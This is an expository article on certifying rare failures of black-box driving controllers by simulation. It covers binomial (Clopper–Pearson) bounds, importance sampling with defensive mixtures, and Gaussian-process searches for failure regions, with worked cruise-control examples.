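# Importance sampling for certifying rare failures of driving controllers

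## Counting failures in simulation and what the count can prove

Adaptive cruise control automatically adjusts a car's speed and keeps a gap to the car ahead. This is hardest when the leading car brakes hard, because the following car must slow early enough to avoid a collision. Engineers can test the controller safely in simulation, starting the cars from as many combinations of gap and speed as the computing budget allows. Whoever has to approve the controller will want to know how often it fails. Importance sampling is a statistical technique designed to estimate the rate of rare failures with fewer runs than the simpler method of drawing test cases at random and counting the failures.

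### What one test consists of

Every simulated run starts from an initial condition θ, which here means the gap between the two cars and the speed of each. It can also include properties that stay fixed during a run but aren't known exactly, such as the strength of the brakes. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues, 2026) treats these properties as extra state variables whose rate of change is zero.

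The run has to meet a specification, a requirement precise enough for a program to check. For cruise control, it might be that the gap stays above zero for 10 seconds. Specifications can get intricate, and engineers often write them in signal temporal logic, a formal language for statements about quantities that change over time. *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026), which records a yearly competition between testing tools, includes a column of five cars among its benchmarks. One requirement is that all four gaps stay above 7.5 units for 50 seconds. Another is that, at every moment of the first 65 seconds, no more than 30 seconds remain before the start of a five-second stretch in which the last two cars stay at least 8 units apart.

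A pass/fail check labels each finished run as a pass or a failure. The tester needs only that label, so the same procedure works on a black box, meaning a controller or simulator that people can run but whose inner workings they do not use in the analysis. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) applies the term both to systems whose model is unknown and to systems too complex to reason about, such as large neural networks. The reason for treating a system as a black box can also be commercial. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) considers a buyer who receives a control policy only as a sealed program or a remote service, because the vendor wants to protect its intellectual property.

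Before testing, designers can usually calculate a candidate set, C, of safe initial conditions from a simple model of the cars. If the model is inaccurate, the set may include unsafe conditions. For example, ignoring reaction time, a car approaching a stationary car at 30 metres per second stops in about 56 metres if it decelerates at 8 m/s², but needs 150 metres at 3 m/s². A candidate set computed from the higher figure includes starting gaps of 60, 100 and 140 metres, all of which end in a collision if the lower figure is correct. (Dietrich and colleagues use the same mismatch, 8 against 3, in their cruise-control experiment.) A more faithful simulator would reveal the error, but its equations are usually too complicated, or too secret, to calculate a safe set from. Testers therefore take the candidate set from the simple model and run the more faithful simulator from points inside it.

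Defining a failure probability also requires a nominal distribution, μ_n, which fixes how likely each initial condition in C is. The failure probability P is the probability that a run violates the specification when its initial condition is drawn from μ_n. P therefore depends on the distribution as well as the controller, so making tailgating more likely under μ_n raises P even if the software is unchanged. Runs drawn from μ_n can't show whether μ_n resembles traffic on a real road, no matter how many there are.

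### Finding a failure, excluding failures, estimating how often they occur

A single collision shows that a candidate set is not safe throughout. Searching for one is called falsification. Competitors in the contest that Khandait and colleagues describe search over initial states and over inputs such as the first car's throttle and brake. Typical tools measure how close each run came to a violation, use that to choose the next run, and stop at the first violation. One tool had a budget of 100 simulations, and two others had 1,500. A successful search does not show how often the controller fails. The tool chose its runs to get closer to a violation, so the share that failed does not estimate P. If the search finds no violation, one may still exist where the tool did not look.

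Formal verification tries to prove that no initial condition in C leads to a violation. It needs a mathematical model of the controller and its surroundings. Corso and colleagues explain that it often scales badly to large systems because the proof has to cover every possible execution. For a black box, such a model is usually unavailable, and ruling out every failure by sampling alone could take an impractically large or even infinite number of runs.

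The remaining approach is failure probability estimation, which allows for some failing runs and estimates how common they are. *Algorithms for Validation*, a textbook on testing autonomous systems by Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues, groups it with falsification as a sampling-based method. Corso and colleagues argue that for many applications nobody can design a system that never violates its specification. A certifier can then compare P, or a trustworthy upper bound on P, with a threshold.

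### Plain Monte Carlo

The direct way to estimate P is to draw N initial conditions independently from μ_n, run the simulator from each, count the failures k and divide. This is plain Monte Carlo, and the estimate k/N equals P on average. Each run is in effect a toss of a biased coin, with variance P(1−P). The average of N such tosses has variance P(1−P)/N. Taking the square root and dividing by P gives the relative error:

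√((1−P)/(NP))

For small P this is close to 1/√(NP), where NP is the expected number of failures, so precision depends almost entirely on how many failures occur. A relative error of 10% requires about 100 failures, which means roughly 10,000 runs if P is 1% and 100 million if P is one in a million. The lecture slides *Certifiable Failure Rate Validation using Importance Sampling + Deep Learning* (2025) call this the "curse of rarity" and note that the first failure alone takes about 1/P runs. That figure is an average, and a tester who makes 1/P runs still has a 37% chance of seeing no failure.

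### From a count to an upper bound

An estimate of P can come out too low by luck, so for certification an upper bound is more useful. For a count of failures there is an exact one. If the true failure probability were e, the chance of seeing k or fewer failures in N independent runs would be

Bin(k, N, e) = Σ_{j=0}^{k} C(N, j) e^j (1−e)^{N−j},

where C(N, j) is the number of ways to choose which j of the N runs fail. This chance falls as e rises: the more failure-prone the controller, the less likely a low count. The tester picks a small number β, for instance 0.05, and takes as the bound the largest e for which Bin(k, N, e) is still at least β. Any larger e would make the observed count too much of a fluke to be credible. This is the binomial bound, also known as binomial tail inversion or the Clopper–Pearson bound.

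The bound is wrong only when it falls below the true P, which happens when the observed k is so low that Bin(k, N, P) is less than β. Let k* be the highest such count. The chance of seeing k* or fewer failures is Bin(k*, N, P), which is less than β by the choice of k*. So the bound is wrong with probability below β for every N and P. Statisticians call this a finite-sample guarantee because it doesn't require N to be large.

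When no run fails, the formula becomes very simple. Only the term (1−e)^N is left, and setting it equal to β gives the bound 1 − β^(1/N), which is never more than ln(1/β)/N. At 95% confidence ln(1/β) is 2.996, hence the rule of thumb:

P ≤ 3/N after N runs without a failure.

Thirty clean runs are compatible with a controller that fails almost one time in ten. Three hundred clean runs certify a failure rate of at most 1%, and certifying one in a million takes three million, all of them clean. At one second of computing per run, three million runs take 35 days on a single processor, which many organisations could manage. But Khandait and colleagues mention an important class of models that need hours for one simulation, and at an hour each, the runs would take more than 340 years. Raising confidence by cutting β from one in twenty to one in a million multiplies the number of runs by only 4.6,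 while a tenfold smaller P always requires ten times as many.

Failures during the test do not rule out a certificate, but they raise the price. GS and colleagues calculated how many runs it takes to certify a failure probability of at most 5% at 90% confidence:

| Failures seen | Runs needed | Observed failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45 | 0% |
| 1 | 77 | 1.3% |
| 5 | 184 | 2.7% |
| 10 | 306 | 3.3% |
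| 100 | 2,275 | 4.4% |

The confidence level limits only the chance of approving a bad controller, so a good one can still be rejected. If P is 0.5%, half the permitted 1%, the chance of 300 clean runs is only 22%. A controller whose true failure rate is close to the threshold needs a very long test.

The exact bound requires far fewer runs than general-purpose inequalities do. For a test without failures, Corso and colleagues give a bound from Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for averages of any quantity confined to a fixed range. Their bound limits the chance of error to 2e^(−2Np₀²), where p₀ is the failure probability to certify. For p₀ of 1% at 95% confidence, the Hoeffding bound requires about 18,400 runs without a failure, while the exact bound requires about 300. The gap is this large because Hoeffding's inequality ignores variance, which is tiny when failures are rare.

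The binomial bound requires that the runs be independent and that the tester fix N beforehand. GS and colleagues make the runs independent by resetting the simulator and drawing a fresh initial state and fresh noise for each one. They also suggest that a tester could save effort by adding runs only while certification still looks feasible, but their table does not cover repeated attempts. For example, a controller that fails in 5% of runs, just too often for the certificates in the table, has a 9.9% chance of passing after 45 runs, which the 90% confidence level allows. If the tester responds to a first failure by continuing to 77 runs, and to a second by continuing to 105, the chance of passing at one of the three checks is about 18%. A tester who wants an open-ended test can instead run until a preset number of failures has occurred. *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Intervals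 for Naive Rare-Event Estimators* (Bai and Lam, 2023) gives the exact interval for that design, based on the distribution of the number of runs.

### What "with 95% confidence" means

P is fixed but unknown, while the bound varies because another set of 300 random starts could give a different count. A confidence level of 1−β, here 95%, means that if testers repeated the whole campaign many times with new random draws, the bound would be at least P in 95% or more of the repetitions. In slides for an MIT course, Patera demonstrates this by simulating many repetitions of a coin-tossing experiment and checking how often the interval contains the true value. *Distribution-Free Probabilistic Environmental Control Barrier Functions with Application to Adaptive Cruise Control* (2026) applies the same check to a different kind of guarantee for a cruise controller. Each trial uses a newly drawn data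 set, and the guarantee passes the check if the required share of driving stays safe in at least a fraction 1−β of the trials.

Three hundred clean runs alone do not show that P has a 95% probability of being below 1%. That claim also needs a prior belief about P, which the Bayesian methods in Corso and colleagues' survey supply. If the prior treats all values of P as equally likely, the Bayesian limit after 300 clean runs is also about 1%, but a more pessimistic prior would give a higher limit. A 95% confidence level also does not mean that 95% of runs are safe. GS and colleagues distinguish the confidence level, which describes the uncertainty left by a finite test, from the threshold on P, which describes how much risk the user will tolerate.

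The guarantee also covers only one bound at a time. Someone who tests twenty bad controllers at 95% confidence should expect to approve about one of them by chance. GS and colleagues certify a controller under nine noise settings at once, so they divide the permitted error among the nine.

### Why the textbook interval is unsafe here

Most introductory courses teach a different formula, based on the normal distribution, which adds a multiple of the estimated standard error, √((k/N)(1−k/N)/N), to the estimate k/N. It is badly wrong for rare failures. If k = 0, the standard error is also 0 and so is the upper limit, which would mean that ten runs without a failure are enough to show that the controller never fails.

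The fault is harder to spot when there are a few failures. Bai and Lam simulated an event of probability one in a million, with enough runs to expect five occurrences, and repeated the experiment 100,000 times. The nominal 95% normal interval contained the true value only about 87% of the time. Almost all the misses were on the dangerous side, because the upper limit falls below the true probability whenever an experiment produces two or fewer failures, which happens 12.5% of the time. The exact interval, the two-sided form of the binomial bound, contained the true value 98% of the time.

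Testers usually trust the normal formula only after enough failures; the threshold in Patera's slides is more than five. Bai and Lam point out that this check is circular. The formula is accurate if the expected number of failures, NP, is large, but the tester does not know P and has to infer NP from the observed count, which relies on the same kind of approximation. In their simulations, coverage was still 93% with 30 expected failures and came close to the nominal 95% from about 50. They recommend the exact interval whenever the confidence level has to be guaranteed. This interval is somewhat wider than necessary, because counts are whole numbers and the error probability cannot be made exactly β, but the extra width seems a minor drawback for a safety certificate.

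### What importance sampling is meant to improve

The binomial bound is valid, but it requires too many runs. In a campaign of three million, nearly every run starts from a comfortable gap and ends without incident. *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI*, an article from DNV, the assurance company that employs one of Dietrich's co-authors, places the accidents in the cruise-control example near the edge of safe operation, which random testing seldom reaches. Importance sampling directs more of the runs there. The quantity to certify is still P under the nominal distribution, and the bound must still hold at the chosen confidence for a finite number of runs. The aim is to get a smaller upper bound on P with the same amount of computing, or the same bound with less.

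## Drawing dangerous cases more often and weighting them back

If a tester starts extra runs from short gaps, more runs end in a collision, and the share of failures overstates P. To correct for this, the tester divides each failure's count by how many times more often its starting gap comes up in the test than under the nominal distribution. A failure from a gap that comes up 250 times as often counts as 1/250 of a failure. Hesterberg (1995), in *Weighted Average Importance Sampling and Defensive Mixture Distributions*, traces the idea to calculations on nuclear shielding in 1950.

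### The weight, and why the estimate is right on average

The test runs come from a proposal distribution, μ_p, which the tester chooses. For each sampled initial condition θ, the tester computes an importance weight:

w(θ) = μ_n(θ) / μ_p(θ)

Here μ_n(θ) and μ_p(θ) are densities, meaning how much probability each distribution packs into a small neighbourhood of θ. The weight is below 1 where the proposal draws more often than the nominal distribution, and above 1 where it draws less often. The weighted loss of a run is

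Z = w(θ) × ℓ(θ),

where ℓ(θ) is 1 if the run from θ fails and 0 if it passes. The estimate of P is the average of Z over the N runs.

Dietrich and colleagues give the short proof that this estimate is unbiased, meaning that it equals P on average. By definition, the mean of Z over draws from μ_p is an integral over the candidate set:

E[Z] = ∫ w(θ) ℓ(θ) μ_p(θ) dθ

Writing out the weight gives

E[Z] = ∫ [μ_n(θ) / μ_p(θ)] ℓ(θ) μ_p(θ) dθ.

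The proposal density cancels:

E[Z] = ∫ ℓ(θ) μ_n(θ) dθ

The last integral is the probability of a failure under the nominal distribution, which is P.

The cancellation works only where μ_p is not zero. He and Owen (2014), in *Optimal mixture weights in multiple importance sampling*, state that the proposal density must be positive wherever a failure is possible under the nominal distribution. If the proposal leaves out some failures, the integral omits them too, and the estimate is too low on average.

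The proof doesn't depend on how the simulator works, so it holds for a black box. But the tester has to compute both densities at every sampled θ, so Dietrich and colleagues keep the distributions simple. They concentrate the extra runs using a surrogate distribution, μ_s, that is uniform over a region of known volume.

The proof also treats the proposal μ_p as fixed, although in practice the tester builds it from a preliminary search for failures. *Error Bounds for Importance Sampling with Estimated Proposal Distributions* (Aeckerle-Willems, Klebanov and Weissmann, 2026) analyses this two-stage procedure. If the proposal covers every failure, fresh draws from it after the search give an unbiased estimate, so a poor search makes the estimate noisier without shifting its average.

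### The perfect proposal

Some proposals give much less noisy estimates than others, and the best one has no noise at all. It is the nominal distribution restricted to the failures:

μ*(θ) = μ_n(θ) ℓ(θ) / P

Every run drawn from μ* fails and has weight μ_n/μ* = P. Z therefore always equals P, so its variance is zero and a single run gives the exact answer.

A tester cannot use this proposal, because its formula contains P and requires the value of ℓ at every point of the candidate set. A tester who had all those values would not need to test. *Robust Importance Sampling for Rare Events via Constrained Gaussian Mixtures* (Lorek, Nowak and colleagues, 2026) mentions that Markov chain methods can sometimes draw from a distribution without knowing its normalising constant, which here is P. But the draws are no longer independent, and computing their weights would still require P. A tester can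 instead find roughly where the failures are and use a surrogate that resembles μ*.

### The defensive mixture

If the surrogate for μ* gives very little probability to some part of the failure region, the few runs that start there have enormous weights, and one of them can dominate the estimate. Lorek and colleagues quote the statistician Art Owen, who called importance sampling "the hardest variance reduction method to use well". Its variance can be infinite even when that of plain Monte Carlo is finite.

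Hesterberg's safeguard is the defensive mixture, which Dietrich and colleagues adopt. Before each run the tester in effect tosses a biased coin. With probability α the initial condition comes from the surrogate, and otherwise it comes from the nominal distribution. The proposal density is therefore

μ_p(θ) = α μ_s(θ) + (1−α) μ_n(θ).

Since μ_s is never negative, dropping its term can only make the denominator of the weight smaller:

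w(θ) = μ_n(θ) / [α μ_s(θ) + (1−α) μ_n(θ)] ≤ μ_n(θ) / [(1−α) μ_n(θ)] = 1/(1−α)

No weight can exceed W_max = 1/(1−α), and the tester knows this limit before the first run. The weight equals this limit wherever the surrogate density is zero. The nominal share also ensures that the proposal covers everything the nominal distribution covers, so the condition for unbiasedness always holds.

Lorek and colleagues use a different safeguard when the nominal distribution is Gaussian. They build the proposal from several Gaussians, each with more than half the nominal covariance in every direction. This keeps the variance finite, but individual weights can still be arbitrarily large. The defensive mixture is the better choice for certification, because a bound that holds after a finite number of runs requires a known limit on the weights.

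Hesterberg recommends drawing a fixed number of runs from each part of the mixture instead of choosing the part at random for each run, as do He and Owen. This can only reduce the variance. However, the runs are then no longer identically distributed, and the confidence bound of Dietrich and colleagues requires that they are.

### A worked example

Suppose only the starting gap varies, rescaled so that the candidate set runs from 0 to 1. The nominal distribution is uniform, and the controller fails whenever the gap is below 0.001, so P = 0.001. A preliminary search has returned the failure-prone set F = [0, 0.002], which is twice as wide as the true failure region. The surrogate is uniform on F, with density 1/0.002 = 500, and α is 0.5.

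| Starting gap | Nominal density | Surrogate density | Proposal density | Weight | Share of runs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.001 | 1 | 500 | 250.5 | 1/250.5 | 25.05% | failure |
| 0.001 to 0.002 | 1 | 500 | 250.5 | 1/250.5 | 25.05% | pass |
| 0.002 to 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 2 | 49.9% | pass |

The weight depends only on where the run starts, so a draw from the nominal half of the mixture that lands in F also has the weight 1/250.5.

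A quarter of the runs now fail, instead of one in a thousand. If 243 out of 1,000 runs end in a collision, the estimate is (243/250.5)/1,000, or 0.00097. The mean of Z is 0.2505 × 1/250.5 = 0.001, consistent with the proof. The mean of Z² is 0.2505 × (1/250.5)², about 4.0×10⁻⁶, so subtracting the squared mean gives a variance of about 3.0×10⁻⁶. Plain sampling has a variance of P(1−P), about 1.0×10⁻³, which is 334 times as large. Reaching a relative error of 10% takes about 300 runs with this proposal and 99,900 with plain sampling.

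### Why not make the weights add up to one

Many users of importance sampling divide the weighted failures by the sum of the weights rather than by N. Sanz-Alonso and Wang (2020), in *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling*, explain that this self-normalised version suits problems in which one density is known only up to a constant factor. Self-normalising makes the estimate biased, because it is now a ratio of two random averages, and the mean of a ratio is generally not the ratio of the means. The bias is extreme for a single run, where the weight cancels and the estimate is 1 if the run fails and 0 if it passes. In the gap example, this single-run estimate averages 0.2505 instead of 0.001.

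The bias shrinks in proportion to 1/N, so it hardly matters in a long campaign. The extra noise can be a bigger problem. Hesterberg estimated a probability of 1% from 40 draws, using a proposal centred on the edge of the rare region with no nominal share. The self-normalised estimate had a mean squared error about 60 times that of the ordinary weighted estimate, and larger than that of plain sampling. A nominal share of one half removed most of the difference. A tester who knows both densities in full gains nothing from normalising when the target is a small probability.

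### A pocket of failures that the search missed

Now suppose the controller also fails for gaps between 0.5 and 0.5005, perhaps because it switches between two modes there, and the search has missed this. The true failure probability is then 0.0015. This range lies outside F, so runs that start there have a weight of 2, and only one run in 4,000 does. Those runs add 0.00025 × 2² = 10⁻³ to the mean of Z², and the variance returns to about 10⁻³. A relative error of 10% now takes about 44,500 runs. Plain sampling would need 66,600, so most of the advantage is gone.

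The estimate is still unbiased, but only because overestimates in a few campaigns offset underestimates in many others. In 78% of campaigns of 1,000 runs, no run starts in the pocket, and the estimate is near 0.001. In the rest, each pocket failure adds 0.002 to the estimate, which is more than P itself.

Removing the nominal share makes the estimate worse. With α = 1, every run starts in F with a weight of 1/500, and no run ever reaches the pocket. The estimate settles at 0.001, which is a third too low, and further testing doesn't correct it. Its variance is about 10⁻⁶, lower than that of the defensive mixture, so the faulty test looks better when judged by variance, the usual measure of precision.

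Hesterberg met a similar danger in a model of an electricity company's winter oil stocks. A shortage had a probability of about 0.003 and could result from an extreme December, an extreme January or several moderately bad months together. A proposal that shifted all the inputs towards scarcity undersampled some of these combinations, and its weights had no upper limit. Hesterberg warned that this problem might not show in the observed weights, because the sample might contain no runs from the undersampled part. He gave the nominal distribution half the draws and added a component for each of the seven combinations of months. This mixture was about 55 times as efficient as plain sampling at estimating the shortage probability, compared with 12 times for a mixture with a single shifted component.

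The sample variance does not reliably reveal the problem either. In the 78% of campaigns that miss the pocket, it is about 3×10⁻⁶, the same as if there were no pocket. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The Sample Size Required in Importance Sampling*, proved that for any tolerance there is a number of runs, the same for every problem, by which the measured variance of the estimate has very probably fallen below that tolerance, even though some problems need arbitrarily many runs. The number in the proof is about 10³⁰³ for a tolerance of 0.1, far more runs than anyone could perform, but they also found the effect in practice. They simulated 100 tosses of a fair coin and reweighted the results to represent a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. The estimated standard deviation stayed fairly small over a million repetitions and was misleading about the actual error. A sound confidence bound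 therefore has to allow for large weights that have not yet appeared, and W_max limits how large they can be.

### The best and worst a defensive mixture can do

Suppose the search is perfect and the surrogate equals μ*. At every failure the proposal density is then

α μ_n/P + (1−α) μ_n = μ_n q/P, where q = α + (1−α)P.

Every failure has the weight P/q. A run fails with probability q, because draws from the surrogate always fail and nominal draws fail with probability P. So Z equals P/q with probability q and is otherwise zero, which gives it the variance

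(P/q)² q(1−q) = P²(1−q)/q.

No other surrogate improves on this. If runs fail with probability q′ under some proposal, Z must average P/q′ over the failing runs for its overall mean to be P. A mean of squares is never below the square of the mean, so the mean of Z² is at least q′(P/q′)² = P²/q′. Nominal draws fail with probability P whatever the surrogate, so q′ can't exceed q, and the mean of Z² is at least P²/q.

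In the gap example the best possible variance is about 1.0×10⁻⁶. The surrogate on F has three times that, because half its draws land on safe gaps. When P is small, q is close to α, and the relative error after N runs is about

√((1−α)/(αN)).

The formula no longer contains P, so the difficulty now lies in the search. With a perfect surrogate, estimating a probability of one in a million to within 10% takes no more runs than estimating one in a thousand, whereas plain sampling takes a thousand times as many.

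The worst case follows from the limit on the weights. The mean of Z² is the integral of w(θ) ℓ(θ) μ_n(θ), which can't exceed W_max P, so the variance is at most W_max P − P². He and Owen give the same limit in a different form. The variance reaches it when the surrogate misses every failure and all the draws from it go to waste. For P = 0.001, the number of runs needed for a relative error of 10% is roughly:

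| α | W_max | Perfect surrogate | Surrogate that misses every failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 1.18 | 563 | 118,000 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 100 | 200,000 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 11 | 1,000,000 |

Plain sampling needs 99,900 runs. Raising α from 0.5 to 0.9 saves about 90 runs if the surrogate is perfect but adds 800,000 if it misses every failure, so a high α is a poor choice unless the search is very trustworthy. Hesterberg generally drew between 10% and 50% of samples from the nominal distribution, which corresponds to α between 0.5 and 0.9. Dietrich and colleagues used an α as low as 0.15 for a quadrotor whose failure-prone set had missed some of the failures.

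### How many runs the theory requires

The variance gives one measure of how many runs a proposal needs. Chatterjee and Diaconis derived another from the ratio

r(θ) = μ*(θ)/μ_p(θ) = w(θ)/P

at the failures. The average of ln r over failures, drawn as they occur under the nominal distribution, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence D from μ* to the proposal, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. They proved that about e^D runs are both necessary and sufficient for the estimate to be close to P in relative terms, as long as ln r does not vary much from one failure to another. With far fewer runs, the estimate very probably falls short of P, which is the dangerous direction for a safety test.

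For plain sampling, r is 1/P at every failure, so e^D is 1,000 in the original gap example. The defensive mixture reduces it to about 4. These figures give only orders of magnitude. For the mixture, the theorem's error bound guarantees an average relative error of 10% only with about 40,000 runs or more, although 300 are enough according to the variance. Chatterjee and Diaconis say they did not try to find the best error bounds.

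With the unnoticed pocket, the condition on ln r fails. Two-thirds of the failures have a ratio of 2.7, and the remaining third have a ratio of 1,333. Averaging the logarithms gives an e^D of 21, but 21 runs have only a 0.5% chance of reaching the pocket at least once. In *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size*, Sanz-Alonso (2016) also considers a measure that here amounts to the average of r. This measure is never smaller than e^D, and he finds it the sharper guide whenever it is finite, as it always is when the weights are bounded. In this example it is 446, which reflects the difficulty of reaching the pocket much better.

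In *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling*, Beh, Flayac and colleagues (2026) consider a sequence of problems in which P may shrink towards zero as N grows. They found that the ratio of the estimate to P tends to 1 if and only if r(θ)/N tends to zero for a failure θ drawn from the nominal distribution. Since r/N equals w/(NP), which is the fraction of P that one failing run adds to the estimate, a typical failure must contribute a negligible share. In a campaign of 1,000 runs, one failure from the pocket contributes 133% of P, so N has to be well above 1,333. For plain sampling, the condition requires N to be much larger than 1/P, which agrees with the error formula for a simple count.

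Beh and colleagues also show that the number of failures in the sample must grow without limit, but that this is not enough. A hundred failures guarantee a relative error of about 10% under plain Monte Carlo, whereas 250 failures from F under importance sampling provide no information about the pocket.

Finally, Beh and colleagues consider a Gaussian nominal distribution in which failures lie beyond a distant flat boundary. Their proposal is the Gaussian closest to μ* in Kullback–Leibler divergence. As the boundary recedes, plain Monte Carlo needs many more than 1/P runs to converge, while importance sampling with this proposal converges as long as the number of runs keeps growing, however slowly. But the proposal becomes so narrow that a few failures have enormous weights, and the variance of the estimate eventually becomes infinite. Beh and colleagues conjecture that once there are enough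 runs for both methods to converge, plain Monte Carlo may converge faster.

The conjecture concerns a proposal without a nominal share. In a defensive mixture the weights can't exceed W_max, so the variance stays finite and is at most about W_max times that of plain sampling. With α = 0.5, the typical error after a given number of runs is at most about 1.4 times that of plain sampling. If the search has gone badly, a defensive mixture can still be slower than plain Monte Carlo, but by at most a factor that the tester chose in advance.

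## Searching for the dangerous initial conditions

A defensive mixture saves many runs only if its surrogate distribution covers the failures, whose locations are unknown before testing. Dietrich and colleagues search for them with a statistical model that predicts the outcomes of untried runs from earlier ones. They enclose the predicted failures in a simple shape and make the surrogate distribution uniform over it. They use these search runs only to build the proposal, and the certificate requires new runs.

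### Predicting the outcome of a run nobody has made

The model is a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions. Each finished run supplies one value of the unknown function, 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass. The model assumes that neighbouring initial conditions tend to have similar outcomes, and a covariance function k specifies how quickly the similarity fades with distance. Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, use

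k(θ, θ′) = s² exp(−|θ − θ′| / ℓ),

where s is the typical size of the variation and ℓ the distance over which the similarity fades. After n runs with labels y, the prediction at an untested θ is a normal distribution with mean and variance

m(θ) = m₀ + kᵀK⁻¹(y − m₀)

σ²(θ) = k(θ, θ) − kᵀK⁻¹k.

Here m₀ is the value assumed before any run, K is the n × n matrix of covariances between the tested points, and k is the vector of covariances between θ and each tested point. The mean equals the label at each tested point and interpolates between them. The uncertainty σ is zero at the tested points and grows with distance from them.

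Dietrich and colleagues fit the labels as if they were ordinary measurements, so the mean can fall below 0 or rise above 1. This does little harm because they use only the boundary where the mean crosses 0.5. Moss and colleagues first apply a logistic transformation to the labels, which keeps every prediction between 0 and 1.

### Choosing the next run

With probability γ, the next run starts from a random point of the candidate set. Otherwise it starts from the point with the lowest Straddle score:

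S(θ) = |m(θ) − 0.5| − κσ(θ)

The first term is small near the predicted boundary between passing and failing. The second lowers the score where the model is unsure, and κ sets how much that uncertainty counts. After each run, the tester refits the model and rescores the points.

For a small example, let only the starting gap vary, from 10 to 60 metres. A run from 10 metres has ended in a collision, and runs from 20 and 60 metres have passed. With s = 0.5, ℓ = 20 metres and m₀ = 0, two candidates for the next run compare as follows:

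| Starting gap | Mean | Uncertainty | Score, κ = 1.96 | Score, κ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 m | 0.485 | 0.247 | −0.47 | −0.73 |
| 40 m | 0 | 0.436 | −0.36 | −0.81 |

With κ = 1.96, the next run starts at 15 metres, close to the boundary. With κ = 3, it starts in the middle of the unexplored stretch. If κ is 1.96 and the run from 15 metres passes, the boundary must lie between 10 and 15 metres. But the best score there is then only −0.35, so the following run starts at 40 metres instead.

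Bryan, Schneider and colleagues introduced the score in *Active Learning For Identifying Function Threshold Boundaries*, with κ = 1.96 and the opposite sign. On a wavy function of two variables, choosing test points by this score took 106 runs on average to classify 99% of test points correctly. Always testing the most uncertain point took 207, and random testing took 617. Choosing points only for their closeness to the boundary had not reached 99% after 10,000 runs, because the tests kept landing on the stretch of boundary already found.

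Pass/fail labels are harder to fit than a wavy function because they jump from 0 to 1. Bryan and colleagues needed 963 runs with the Straddle score on a function with jumps, compared with 7,727 when runs were chosen at random. Betti, Chatzi and Tiso (2026), in *Efficient regime boundary detection in discontinuous simulation models*, warn that Gaussian processes with smooth covariance functions blur such jumps and can misplace the boundary. They fit the boundary directly with a support vector machine, a standard classifier, and spread new runs along it. Their method often needed fewer runs than competing methods, especially for strongly curved boundaries and problems with more variables.

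The tester also has to choose κ. *Active Learning for Level Set Estimation Using Randomized Straddle Algorithms* (2024) removes that choice by drawing a new κ² at every step from a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom. κ exceeds 1.96 in about 15% of the draws.

The random starts are there to find failures far from any known boundary. On a problem with two separate failure regions and a budget of 90 runs, Moss and colleagues found that refining known boundaries alone gave an estimate of P that was off by 94%, while exploring alone was off by 4%. But when γ is modest, the random starts are unlikely to find small pockets. If γ is 0.1, a search of 1,000 runs includes about 100 random starts. Together they have a 5% chance of hitting a pocket that fills 0.05% of the candidate set, like the one the search missed in the earlier gap example.

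### From a predicted region to a distribution

When the search ends, Dietrich and colleagues compute the convex hull of all the points predicted to fail, which is the smallest shape without dents that contains them. This hull is the failure-prone set F. It is a polytope, a body with flat faces, or a polygon in two dimensions. The surrogate density is one divided by the volume of F everywhere inside F, and zero outside.

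The hull can be too large or too small, and the two errors have very different costs. Suppose the nominal distribution is uniform, and F contains every failure but is c times as large as the true failure region. For small P, the weight inside F is then about cP/α. The mean of Z² is P times this weight, so a relative error of 10% takes about 100(c/α − 1) runs. If F misses some failures instead, those keep the maximum weight of 1/(1−α). With α = 0.5, the number of runs needed is roughly:

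| Failure-prone set | P = 0.001 | P = one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly the failure region | 100 | 100 |
| Ten times too large | 1,900 | 1,900 |
| Exact, but missing 1% of the failures | 2,100 | 2,000,000 |
| None (plain sampling) | 99,900 | 100,000,000 |

An oversized set wastes runs on safe initial conditions. This waste doesn't depend on how rare failures are, whereas the penalty for missing a failure grows in proportion to 1/P. A tester should therefore err on the side of a larger set. The convex hull does this for failures the model predicts, but it doesn't protect against failures the model misses.

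When failures are scattered, a single hull requires many runs. In a square candidate set one unit wide, with a failing patch 0.02 wide in each of two opposite corners, the hull is a diagonal band across the whole square, about 50 times as large as the two patches together. Reaching 10% error takes about 9,400 runs with this hull and 100 with a separate polytope around each patch. Dietrich and colleagues recommend grouping scattered failures into clusters, fitting a polytope to each cluster, and defining the surrogate over their union.

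### Other methods that work from pass or fail

A much older method, from *Adaptive importance sampling for probabilistic validation of advanced driver assistance systems* (Gietelink, De Schutter and Verhaegen, 2006), was tried on adaptive cruise control itself. It starts with plain sampling, then places a small bump of probability, called a kernel, on every failing run. The sum of the bumps is a kernel density estimate, which serves as the proposal. Failures drawn from the nominal distribution are draws from the perfect proposal μ*, so the estimate approximates μ* directly and can take any shape.

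In the test, a car travels at 30 m/s, 40 metres behind another vehicle that brakes to a stop. A run counts as unsafe if the time to collision falls below 6 seconds, which happens in 3.6% of cases. The method needed at most 2,810 runs, 8.2 times fewer than the 23,026 that a general-purpose bound requires. Most of this saving came from replacing that bound with an approximate binomial calculation, which on its own cut the number to 4,804. The better proposal distribution reduced it by a further factor of about 1.7.

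The method also depends on finding failures by plain sampling. In this example, the first stage of 2,391 runs would contain about 87 failures. If P were one in a million, those runs would almost certainly contain none, so there would be no failures at which to place kernels.

Bayesian safety validation, by Moss and colleagues, is closer to the search by Dietrich and colleagues. It also fits a Gaussian process, but chooses three new points in each round. One is where the model is most uncertain, one is on the predicted boundary of the failure region, and one is drawn at random from the predicted failure region. The first two rules initially favour points that are likely under the nominal distribution, but this preference fades as the search goes on.

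Moss and colleagues applied the method to a neural network that detects runways in camera images, varying the glide slope angle and the distance to the runway. The network missed the runway in 571 of 999 simulated approaches, compared with about six expected under plain sampling. The estimate of the failure probability P settled near 0.58% after just over 400 runs. In 2023 the method was already supplementing the US certification process for an autonomous cargo aircraft.

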